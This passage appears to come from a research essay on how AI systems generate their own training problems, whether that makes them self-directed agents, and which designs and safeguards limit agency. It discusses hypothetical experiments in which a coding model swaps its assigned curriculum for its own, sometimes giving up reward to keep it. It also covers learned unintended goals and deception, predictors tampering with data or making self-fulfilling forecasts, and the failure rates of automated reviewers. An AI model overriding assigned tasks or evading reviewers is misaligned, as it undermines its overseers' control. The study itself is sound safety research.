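PAIRED's classification changes from extrinsic to autotelic when the system includes the adversary as well as the learner. Colas and colleagues give a similar example. The game-playing system Agent57 starts each attempt by selecting a number that sets the balance between its task reward and a reward for exploring. Its developers described this as a way of adjusting the reward and didn't mention goals. But if one interprets the number as a goal and counts the mechanism that selects it as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic, even though the program is unchanged.

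Absolute Zero uses one network to generate problems and to learn from them, so no line can separate its generator from its learner. But the process that makes the network write learnable problems also includes parts outside it: the formula for learnability, the store of earlier tasks, the Python checker and the training algorithm. Whether goal generation is "fully internal", as Sigaud and colleagues require, therefore still depends on whether one counts these parts as belonging to the system.

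Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is a feature of agency in general. To decide whether something is an agent, an observer must make four choices, which together form a *reference frame*:

- The observer has to draw a boundary around the system. When a person uses a stick, for instance, the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
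- The observer has to choose causal variables in order to decide whether the system is the source of its actions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this about their own test.
- The observer needs a rule for which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C behaves exactly as if that were its goal. A reward function that gives zero for everything also fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good.
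- The observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. ULEE's main policy improves over 30 attempts without any change to its weights. One observer could call this adaptation, while another could say that the policy is a fixed rule whose input includes its earlier attempts.

Abel and colleagues argue for this view philosophically and leave a formal proof to future research. They also leave open how to choose a frame. One option they discuss is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour, an idea they connect with Dennett.

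Some answers are still better than others, because the right boundary for the system depends on the practical question. A developer who plans to put PAIRED's learner in a robot needs to know whether the learner directs itself, because the adversary won't be in the robot. A developer who wants to leave Absolute Zero running unattended for a month should consider the whole training program, since all of it will affect which problems the model writes.

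Redrawing the boundary also can't give a system any new ability. An observer who calls Agent57 autotelic is describing how its parts fit together. A developer can't infer from that label whether Agent57 would choose goals in a new situation or keep pursuing them if the selection mechanism were removed.

### Chosen exercises and unchosen ends

Even if Absolute Zero and its training program count as one system, one could still object that the system chooses only its exercises. Its designers decided that it should practise on problems it sometimes solves, because they wanted a model that was better at coding and maths.

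*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, 2024) describes a three-level hierarchy. *Purposes* are what designers or users want from the robot. *Desires* are the robot's internal representations of these purposes, independent of any particular setting. *Goals* are specific states to achieve in a particular setting. For instance, a user might want a tidy home, the robot might represent this as a desire for objects to be in their places, and in one kitchen it might set itself the goal of putting a cup on a certain shelf.

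In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025), the robot still generates its own tasks, but a user's purpose directs it towards tasks that involve relevant objects. Cartoni and colleagues report that this can have advantages over existing methods that lack this focus. A robot can therefore set its own goals while people control what those goals are for. Absolute Zero's learnability reward works similarly to a desire in this scheme, because it turns the designers' purpose into a rule for choosing particular problems.

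In ULEE, the system picks every goal itself, but the designer chooses the type of goal, and that choice can affect what the system becomes good at. Pappalardo trained one version on goals based on object counts and another on goals that required reproducing the agent's position and the exact arrangement of the grid. He then tested both on tasks from another set of grid worlds, after 20 attempts to adapt. On a task that required unlocking a door, the object-count version had an average return of 0.75 and the exact-arrangement version 0.02. In a large empty room, the object-count version averaged 0.23 and the other 0.53, although results there varied a lot between training runs.

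The opposing argument is that people don't choose their basic drives either, such as hunger and curiosity, yet they direct their own lives. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's comparison between programmers and nature supports it, as does Luck and d'Inverno's factory robot. Colas and colleagues similarly observe that the processes by which people discover skills came from an evolutionary process that maximized reproductive success, and don't aim at any particular future task.

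Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, also argue that an agent can be autonomous while being influenced from outside. An agent that decided everything for itself, with no concern for human needs or ethics, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They propose defining autonomy as the ability to set one's own goals and learn to achieve them using one's own learning signals. Their model is a child, whose behaviour adults can't fully control but can influence through teaching. On this view, a designer could shape how an agent represents or selects its goals without making it less autonomous.

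The comparison with people rebuts the view that a self-directed agent must choose its own ends from the very beginning. No person meets that standard, and it leads to the regress that Luck and d'Inverno wanted to avoid, since choosing a first end would require an earlier reason to prefer it. But the comparison doesn't show that Absolute Zero is self-directed, because a thermostat didn't choose its target temperature either, and it isn't self-directed. Defenders of Absolute Zero's autonomy need to show that it resembles people in some further way.

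The learnability reward also resembles reproductive success more than hunger. Reproductive success guided the evolution of human drives but isn't itself a drive that people feel. Hunger is part of a person and affects what they do from hour to hour, while the reward is a formula in the training program that is no longer used once training stops. The counterpart to hunger would be a lasting tendency in the network, produced by training, to seek out problems the model can almost solve.

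PAIRED's adversary can't have this tendency once its weights stop changing, since it gets no information about the learner. An Absolute Zero model could have it, since the same network writes the problems and solves them.

A different reply is that designers choose a reward to control what a system becomes, whereas evolution has no intentions. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want an agent's actions to be *authentic*, and they borrow a definition that excludes actions resulting from outside manipulation or distortion. They still accept goals from a programmer as a starting point, although a designer's deliberate choice of reward might seem to disqualify a system under that definition. They judge the system by whether its own experience then leads it to new goals. This seems the better standard, since parents who deliberately encourage an interest in music don't prevent their child from becoming a self-directed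 musician.

A system could therefore be self-directed even if its designers chose its goal. That depends on whether training has given the network a lasting preference of its own and whether that preference leads to anything its designers didn't specify. Humans didn't choose their drives either, but that doesn't show that a machine is self-directed.

### What would count as evidence?

Developers mostly judge these systems by what their learners can do. Colas and colleagues list several ways to evaluate autotelic agents, including how much of an environment they explore, how well they do on new goals and how quickly they learn later tasks. They also suggest examining the goals an agent generates, which bears more directly on self-direction. Experiments could go further by testing whether a preference for certain problems persists, transfers to new choices and withstands attempts to replace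 it.

The first would remove the learnability reward and observe which problems the system then writes. Stopping training isn't informative on its own, because a frozen network will keep its habits whether or not they reflect a preference, so the experimenter also has to change what the system can do.

Suppose an Absolute Zero model writes half its tasks about text and half about arithmetic, and solves 30% of each. The experimenter removes the reward for writing tasks and trains the model on other people's text tasks until it solves 95% of them. With eight attempts per task, the removed reward would now have averaged about 0.05 for a text task and 0.64 for an arithmetic task. A model that still chose tasks for their learnability would shift towards arithmetic, while one that wrote from habit would keep writing about text. If the extra practice affected the model's choices at all, it would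 probably make text tasks more likely, so a shift to arithmetic would be hard to explain as habit.

Zhao and colleagues trained a version of Absolute Zero without a reward for writing problems. Because that version never received the reward, its scores can't show whether a preference would persist after the reward is removed.

In the second experiment, the system would choose among activities unlike those in its training. The experimenter might show a model that had written only Python tasks a sample of its results on chess puzzles, chemistry questions and translations, then let it choose which to practise. If it tended to pick the ones it could almost do, the preference might have spread beyond programming. But the preference could also come from human advice about practising at the right level, which is common in language models' training data. To check, the experimenter would give the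 same choice to the original model and to a copy trained on tasks written by people. Only a stronger preference in the self-taught model than in either of these would suggest that writing its own curriculum had caused it.

ULEE's results are evidence that its skills transfer to new settings, but not that its choice of goals does. Its main policy coped with new goals, rules and room layouts, but the environment always determined what earned reward. These tests didn't include the goal-search policy, which had learned to find difficult goals. A more direct test would be to put that policy in an unfamiliar grid, stop rewarding it for finding difficult goals, and check whether it still looks for them.

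The third experiment would replace the system's curriculum with someone else's and see whether it resists. Most learners have no means of resisting. A mouse in PAIRED can only move around whichever maze it gets, so its compliance is not evidence of what it prefers. A coding model with access to its own task files could replace the assigned problems with its own, or spend time on its own problems first. If the assigned problems earned just as much reward, either choice would suggest that the model valued its own curriculum for some reason other than reward. The evidence would be stronger if the model gave up reward to keep its curriculum.

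Compliance would be harder to interpret, because a self-directed agent can also be teachable. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues describe research in which children play freely before they are taught. The children get to know the toys and develop their own interests, and the tutor then has to draw them towards a different goal and keep them interested in it. A child who goes along with the tutor hasn't lost those earlier interests and may return to the original game when the lesson ends. An experimenter could likewise assign a curriculum for a while, then let the system choose again without rewarding its choices. If the system returned to its earlier kinds of problems, that would suggest a lasting preference even if it had never resisted, provided that a copy that had never written its own curriculum didn't make the same choices.

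## Can problems be chosen without creating an agent?

The experiments just described would look for self-direction in an existing system. A developer can also try to avoid building a self-directed system. The two design decisions that matter most here are whether training changes the generator and whether the learner acts or only predicts.

An acting learner affects what happens next. If the mouse turns left, it may miss the cheese, so training strengthens moves because of their consequences. A predicting learner receives part of a sequence, such as a sentence, and gives a probability for each possible next item. Its predictions don't affect how the sequence continues, and training raises the probability it gives to the item that came next. Absolute Zero's model counts as an acting learner, even though many of its problems involve working out a program's output, because it can write out its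 reasoning first and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a correct answer.

### Four arrangements

| Generator and learner | Example | What training optimizes | What remains afterwards | Where agency could enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed generator, predicting learner | Random programs whose output the learner predicts | Accuracy on a fixed mixture | A predictor | Through people who use its predictions to choose actions |
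| Fixed generator, acting learner | Random mazes | Average reward on a fixed mixture | A policy | In the learner |
| Trained generator, predicting learner | Self-play pretraining, described below | The learner's accuracy and the generator's own reward | A predictor, and the generator if someone keeps it | In the generator during training, and later through use of the predictor |
| Trained generator, acting learner | PAIRED | The learner's reward and the generator's own reward | A policy, and the generator if someone keeps it | In the learner, the generator or the loop that joins them |

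A random sampler never adapts to the effects of its choices, so it isn't an agent by the test described earlier. But a learner that takes actions can still pick up an unintended goal from the levels it trains on, as the network in CoinRun did. Training a predictor instead could do more to avoid creating an agent, if a generator can still find useful problems for it.

### Predicting the output of programs

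Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested the third arrangement in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They started with two networks of the same design, both with random weights. One, the generator, wrote programs in a tiny language with eight basic instructions and ten shorthand ones, which can express any computation given enough time and memory. When run, each program output a series of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the other network, the learner, predicted each byte from the ones before it. One program, for example, printed 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on.

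Reinforcement learning trains the generator, so it needs a reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can make its output as hard as it likes by adding random bytes. They instead reward output that would teach the learner more of what it has recently been able to learn:

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta L(y;\theta_e),\; P_e \odot \left(\theta_{\lfloor e/2 \rfloor} - \theta_e\right)\right\rangle\right|$$

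Here *y* is the output, θₑ are the learner's weights in round *e*, and *L* is its prediction error. The gradient, ∇L, gives how strongly and in which direction *y* would change each weight. The bracket on the right gives how far each weight has moved since the halfway point, so round 1,000 is compared with round 500. *P*ₑ scales each weight by the training algorithm's step size for that weight.

Suppose the learner has only two weights, the scaling is 1, and the first weight has risen by 0.4 since the halfway point while the second hasn't moved. A sequence with a gradient of (−2, 0) would push the first weight further up and earn 0.8. One with a gradient of (0, −2) would change the second weight just as much but earn nothing, because the learner hasn't been making progress in that direction. A sequence the learner has nearly mastered might have a gradient of (−0.1, 0) and earn 0.04.

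The learner never trained on text, images or any other natural data. After training, Cowsik and colleagues measured how well it predicted such data in bits per byte, where lower is better. A uniform guess among the 256 possible byte values scores 8. The first two columns of numbers below are for the averaged predictions of four networks with 1 million parameters each.

| Data | Trained on random programs | Trained with the generator | Scaling exponent | Published exponents for training on such data |
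|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images | 7.83 | 5.96 | 0.066 or 0.145, depending on byte order | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech (8-bit) | 3.93 | 2.27 | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 | 0.249 | None found |
| C code | 7.92 | 4.16 | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal mathematics | 7.39 | 3.38 | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

The exponents come from fitting the curve *L*(*C*) = *E* + *AC*^(−α) to larger and longer runs, where *L* is the error, *C* is the amount of computing, and *E* is a floor that more computing can't lower. For web text, α is 0.123, so ten times the computing removes about 25% of the error above the floor. The error falls at a rate comparable to that of models trained on real text, but it is much higher. At 5.34 bits per byte, the small networks typically gave the correct byte of text a probability of about 2.5%,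 compared with 0.4% for a uniform guess.

Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by separating universal structure, such as copying and recursion, from contingent information, such as the facts and spellings in a particular set of documents. Self-play can supply only the universal structure. They chose training settings by measuring error on web text and DNA, so a little information about natural data leaked into training. Their largest models have fewer than 25 million parameters, and nobody yet knows whether the trend continues in larger ones.

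The generator found programs that random sampling would rarely produce. Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences appeared by round 512, whereas 164 million randomly sampled programs produced none of them. The learner still did better on text and code when trained on grammar-like sequences from a hand-designed source, but self-play led to better results on images, music and speech.

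The generator's pursuit of its reward seems to explain only part of the gain. In one control, the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs in each round, so the rewards no longer matched the programs that earned them. Error on web text rose from 5.34 to 5.96, still far below the 7.75 for random programs, so about three-quarters of the improvement on that measure remained.

### Does the curriculum give a predictor a goal?

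The generator can't change the success test, which always compares the learner's prediction with the next byte, but it can greatly change what the learner expects. Suppose a sequence begins 1, 2 and continues with 3 if the program adds 1 each time, or with 4 if it doubles. If the generator writes the adding program nine times as often as the doubling one, the best prediction is 90% for 3 and 10% for 4. A different curriculum could reverse these figures.

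A learner can expect a 3 without trying to bring one about, and in training it has no way to bring one about. It can still make mistakes that resemble goal misgeneralization. On a test that asked for the larger or smaller of several numbers, the learner got 6 to 8% right before seeing any examples, because it tended to copy bytes it had already seen. That habit would fail wherever the answer was a new number. But copying in the wrong place makes the learner's predictions wrong, whereas the mouse that seeks the corner uses its skill to produce an outcome nobody wanted.

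The distinction becomes less clear once someone uses the predictor. After about eight examples of adding two bytes, the learner could do the addition, so it can pick up a task from its input. A much larger predictor might likewise continue a description of an agent pursuing a goal. If a program carried out each predicted action and fed the result back to the predictor, the two together would behave like the agent.

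### Choosing experiments for a "Scientist AI"

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building advanced AI around prediction. In the proposed system, called Scientist AI, a world model would produce theories that explain the data, with a probability for each. An inference machine would then use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Scientist AI is still a research plan.

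They argue that dangerous agency needs three things: *affordances* (the ability to affect the world), *goal-directedness* and *intelligence*. Removing any one should prevent most of the danger. They aim to remove goal-directedness and also restrict affordances, in case one measure fails.

A system is goal-directed in their sense if it prefers one outcome to another without that preference following from the evidence. An ordinary classifier doesn't qualify, but one that places double weight on one class does. Showing a class twice as often has the same effect on training, on average, as doubling its weight, so a generator could introduce this kind of preference through its choice of examples alone. Suppose half of all blurred pet photographs show cats and half show dogs, and nothing in the blur distinguishes them. A classifier that trains on the cat photographs twice as often as the dog photographs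 will learn to assign "cat" a probability of 67% instead of 50%. A generator can avoid this by choosing only the questions and getting the answers from the world.

Experiments work this way. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a generator to propose experiments that would best distinguish between the current theories, which people would then carry out or simulate. The standard measure of this is information gain:

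$$I(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(o \mid t, e)}{P(o \mid e)}\right]$$

where *e* is an experiment, *t* is a theory and *o* is an outcome. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment that gives "yes" under one and "no" under the other has an information gain of 1 bit. One that gives "yes" 75% of the time under the first theory and 25% under the second is worth 0.19 bits. Tossing a coin is worth nothing, because both theories predict the same odds. Information gain therefore excludes pure noise, much as regret excludes impossible mazes.

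The plan is to train the generator without running real experiments. A program would sample a candidate experiment, then a theory, then an outcome that the theory predicts. Many such samples would be used to train another network to estimate an experiment's information gain. The generator would then learn to propose experiments more often when their estimated gain is higher. Its reward comes from imagined outcomes, so laboratory results can't reward it directly.

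This is still a trained generator with a reward, so it belongs to the third arrangement. Bengio and colleagues recognize that such a system might propose experiments that tamper with the source of its information, and they would exclude those. They would also use another copy of the Scientist AI to estimate the risk of each proposal and block dangerous ones.

The predictor needs other precautions. An AI that tried to maximize its long-term accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable, so the training objective would depend only on fixed data. A forecast can also make itself true, for instance by influencing an election, so users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The system would keep no memory between questions. A theory with a hidden agenda would take longer to describe, and ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable before considering the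 evidence. The researchers acknowledge that this last threat needs more study.

The weakest point is probably the research cycle as a whole, in which the system proposes an experiment, people run it, and the result changes what the system proposes next. Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding the system's outputs and new observations into its next question would turn it into an agent. The people keep the cycle from being an autonomous agent only if they sometimes refuse to run an experiment. If a laboratory ran every proposal automatically, it would have built something that acts on the world to gain information, even if each component only predicted or proposed.

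### Dividing research among services

The laboratory could also divide the cycle into jobs that each end. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI can automate research and development, including research on AI itself, without a general-purpose agent. Specialized systems would perform *services*, which LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document is a service, but trying to increase a company's profits indefinitely isn't.

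Choosing training problems could be a service too. One system might write 10,000 mazes within an hour and stop, another might train a learner on them for a day, and a third might test the learner. Drexler argues more generally that optimizing a system for a bounded task is a bounded task, even when the task is to design a system that designs other systems. He expects people to move from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating results.

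He also argues that stronger optimization can make a system safer. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't make it faster. If developers penalize a maze-writing system for computing time and side effects, training should likewise remove abilities that don't help it write mazes. This works only if the penalty is large enough and the task doesn't require broad abilities. A service that must invent problems for a highly capable learner may need to know a lot about that learner.

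Drexler doesn't reject open-ended learning. He suggests that even if it produced a risky agent, developers could use that agent's skills to build compact systems that lack its goals and much of its knowledge. He also acknowledges that systems which learn to act flexibly in the physical world or among people pose special risks.

The bounds on each service don't automatically limit the combined system. Suppose a company repeatedly ran the three maze services and kept whichever versions produced the highest scores. That selection would be an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied, and it could favour behaviour that no single service was meant to have. The company would need to limit the outer loop as well, or have a person decide after each round whether to continue.

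### Does invention have to be open-ended?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, doubt that a bounded process can go far enough. They call a system open-ended if, to a given observer, the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after studying the first *t* items. The two conditions are

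$$\forall t,\; \forall T>t,\; \exists T'>T:\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\forall T,\; \forall t<t'<T:\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The first condition is that something harder to predict always lies ahead, and the second is that studying more of the past always helps. A television showing random static fails the first condition once the viewer has learned that it is static. One that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels fails the second, because earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next.

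They argue, roughly, that a superhuman system must by definition do things no human can, so it has to make discoveries that are new to people. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't keep doing this, because an observer who has learned the dataset's patterns will eventually stop being surprised. It is also unlikely that anyone could collect a dataset in advance that teaches discovery, since people rarely record their false starts. They conclude that the system must produce its own ideas and test them against some source of evidence.

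Existing curricula eventually stop producing improvement. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, started to plateau after about a month. Hughes and colleagues think further improvement would have required both a larger network and richer tasks.

If the argument is right, it rules out relying on a fixed generator, but it doesn't show that the learner has to act for reward. One of the paper's examples, FunSearch, discovers mathematics by repeatedly changing programs and testing them. The Scientist AI would also receive new evidence. The real disagreement is over whether evidence that comes through people, one approved experiment at a time, would arrive fast enough and in enough variety, which neither side has tested.

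Giving the generator more freedom can make the system harder to control. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether people can predictably control a system without losing the creativity that makes it useful. ATLAS shows this trade-off on a small scale. Its fixed list of conditions lets the researchers know roughly what the learner will practise, but it also limits what the generator can invent. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that restrictions which work early on may stop working as the system changes, so someone has to keep revising them.

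Hughes and colleagues call this problem unsolved. They point out that people can't guide a system whose products they don't understand. By their definition, such a system would also stop being open-ended for human observers, because people could no longer learn from it.

### Could the order of training help?

In his 2020 series *Shaping safer goals*, Richard Ngo proposes using the most agent-like training first and the least agent-like last. He describes the ideas in the series as speculative brainstorming. He ranks four kinds of training from the safest, which he thinks are the hardest way to produce a generally capable system, to the most dangerous:

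1. Answering questions correctly.
2. Reinforcement learning on limited tasks, such as games.
3. Reinforcement learning on general tasks in large simulations over long periods.
4. Reinforcement learning in competition with other agents.

Competition provides increasingly hard problems because opponents improve too, but it might also teach deception and aggression. Long tasks in large simulations could reward large-scale goals. Ngo's curriculum would therefore start with the fourth kind, move to the third once the system was competent, and finish with question answering. Developers of language models usually work in the opposite order, starting with text prediction and then moving to reinforcement learning.

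The plan depends on two guesses. The first is that the safer kinds of training are hard mainly at the start, so a system that already understands the world could keep improving by answering questions. Ngo compares this with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before the age of two but earned a degree in four years. He suggests that evolution had already prepared her brain to learn from limited information. The second guess is that the system wouldn't keep dangerous motives from the earlier stages. In case it does, he suggests finding and removing the parts of the network responsible for pursuing goals.

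The maze experiments make the second guess look doubtful. Training corrected the corner-seeking mouse when it met mazes where going to the corner reduced its reward. Training on questions about history or chemistry might never penalize a tendency to deceive rivals, so that tendency could survive unnoticed. Researchers could remove it only if it occupied a separable part of the network, and those who edited the maze-solving network apparently didn't find everything in it that tracked the cheese.

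One reader of the proposal objected that question answering isn't especially safe either. The reader argued that a system must be able to plan a route to give directions to the bank, and that it may need to model people and pursue a long-term aim such as profit to write a good advertising slogan. Another reader accepted the ranking but thought every option was so likely to end in disaster that the differences hardly mattered. Ngo replied that this depends on how likely one thinks disaster is, and that a system could plausibly be much more intelligent than people but much less agentic.

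Self-play pretraining offers some evidence that training may not need to start with competition. Cowsik and colleagues took a learner that had only predicted program outputs and trained it on natural data. It converged after 320 million tokens on recorded sounds, compared with 496 million from random weights, and after 421 million on images, compared with 588 million. These figures exclude the compute used for self-play, and the final difference in accuracy was small. Still, they suggest that prediction can help a network get started, at least at this scale.

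### What the safeguards cost

A developer can *discard the generator* after training. This removes whatever the generator was pursuing, but only if the generator is a separate network, which it is not in Absolute Zero. The learner can still benefit from problems the generator has already written. Cowsik and colleagues saved generators at 16 points during training, sampled 4.19 million programs from them and trained a new learner on this fixed collection. Learners learned more from collections that included later generators. However, a fixed collection doesn't adapt, so a learner that masters it has nothing new to practise. If a system is meant to keep making discoveries, discarding the generator ends that process. Discarding it also doesn't remove a goal the learner has already acquired.

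*Keeping people in charge of the success test* takes almost no extra work when the learner predicts, because its predictions are checked against what came next. When the learner acts, it limits training to tasks that people can score. The generator's reward needs the same attention. When Cowsik and colleagues reversed that reward, the learner's error on web text rose to 10.62 bits per byte, worse than guessing. A more plausible rule, which rewarded the measured drop in the learner's error, still left the error at 7.40, partly because some runs failed. The researchers had to try several rules to find a good one, and developers may have to repeat that work as systems grow. Even with a correct success test, a learner can still learn the wrong goal, as happened in CoinRun.

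*Reviewing proposed problems* is practical when there are few of them, as in a laboratory that runs ten experiments a week. But a person who spent ten seconds on each of 4.19 million programs would need about 11,600 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work. An automatic reviewer is faster but makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of a million problems are harmful, and the reviewer catches 99% of these but also rejects 1% of the harmless ones. It would let one harmful problem through and reject about 10,000 harmless ones, perhaps including the most unusual.

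Reviewers also have to examine the problems as a set. Someone who checked the CoinRun levels one at a time would have approved them all and missed that the coin was always at the right-hand end. To catch such a fault, a reviewer has to look for what stays the same across the set and guess which of those regularities a learner might mistake for the goal.
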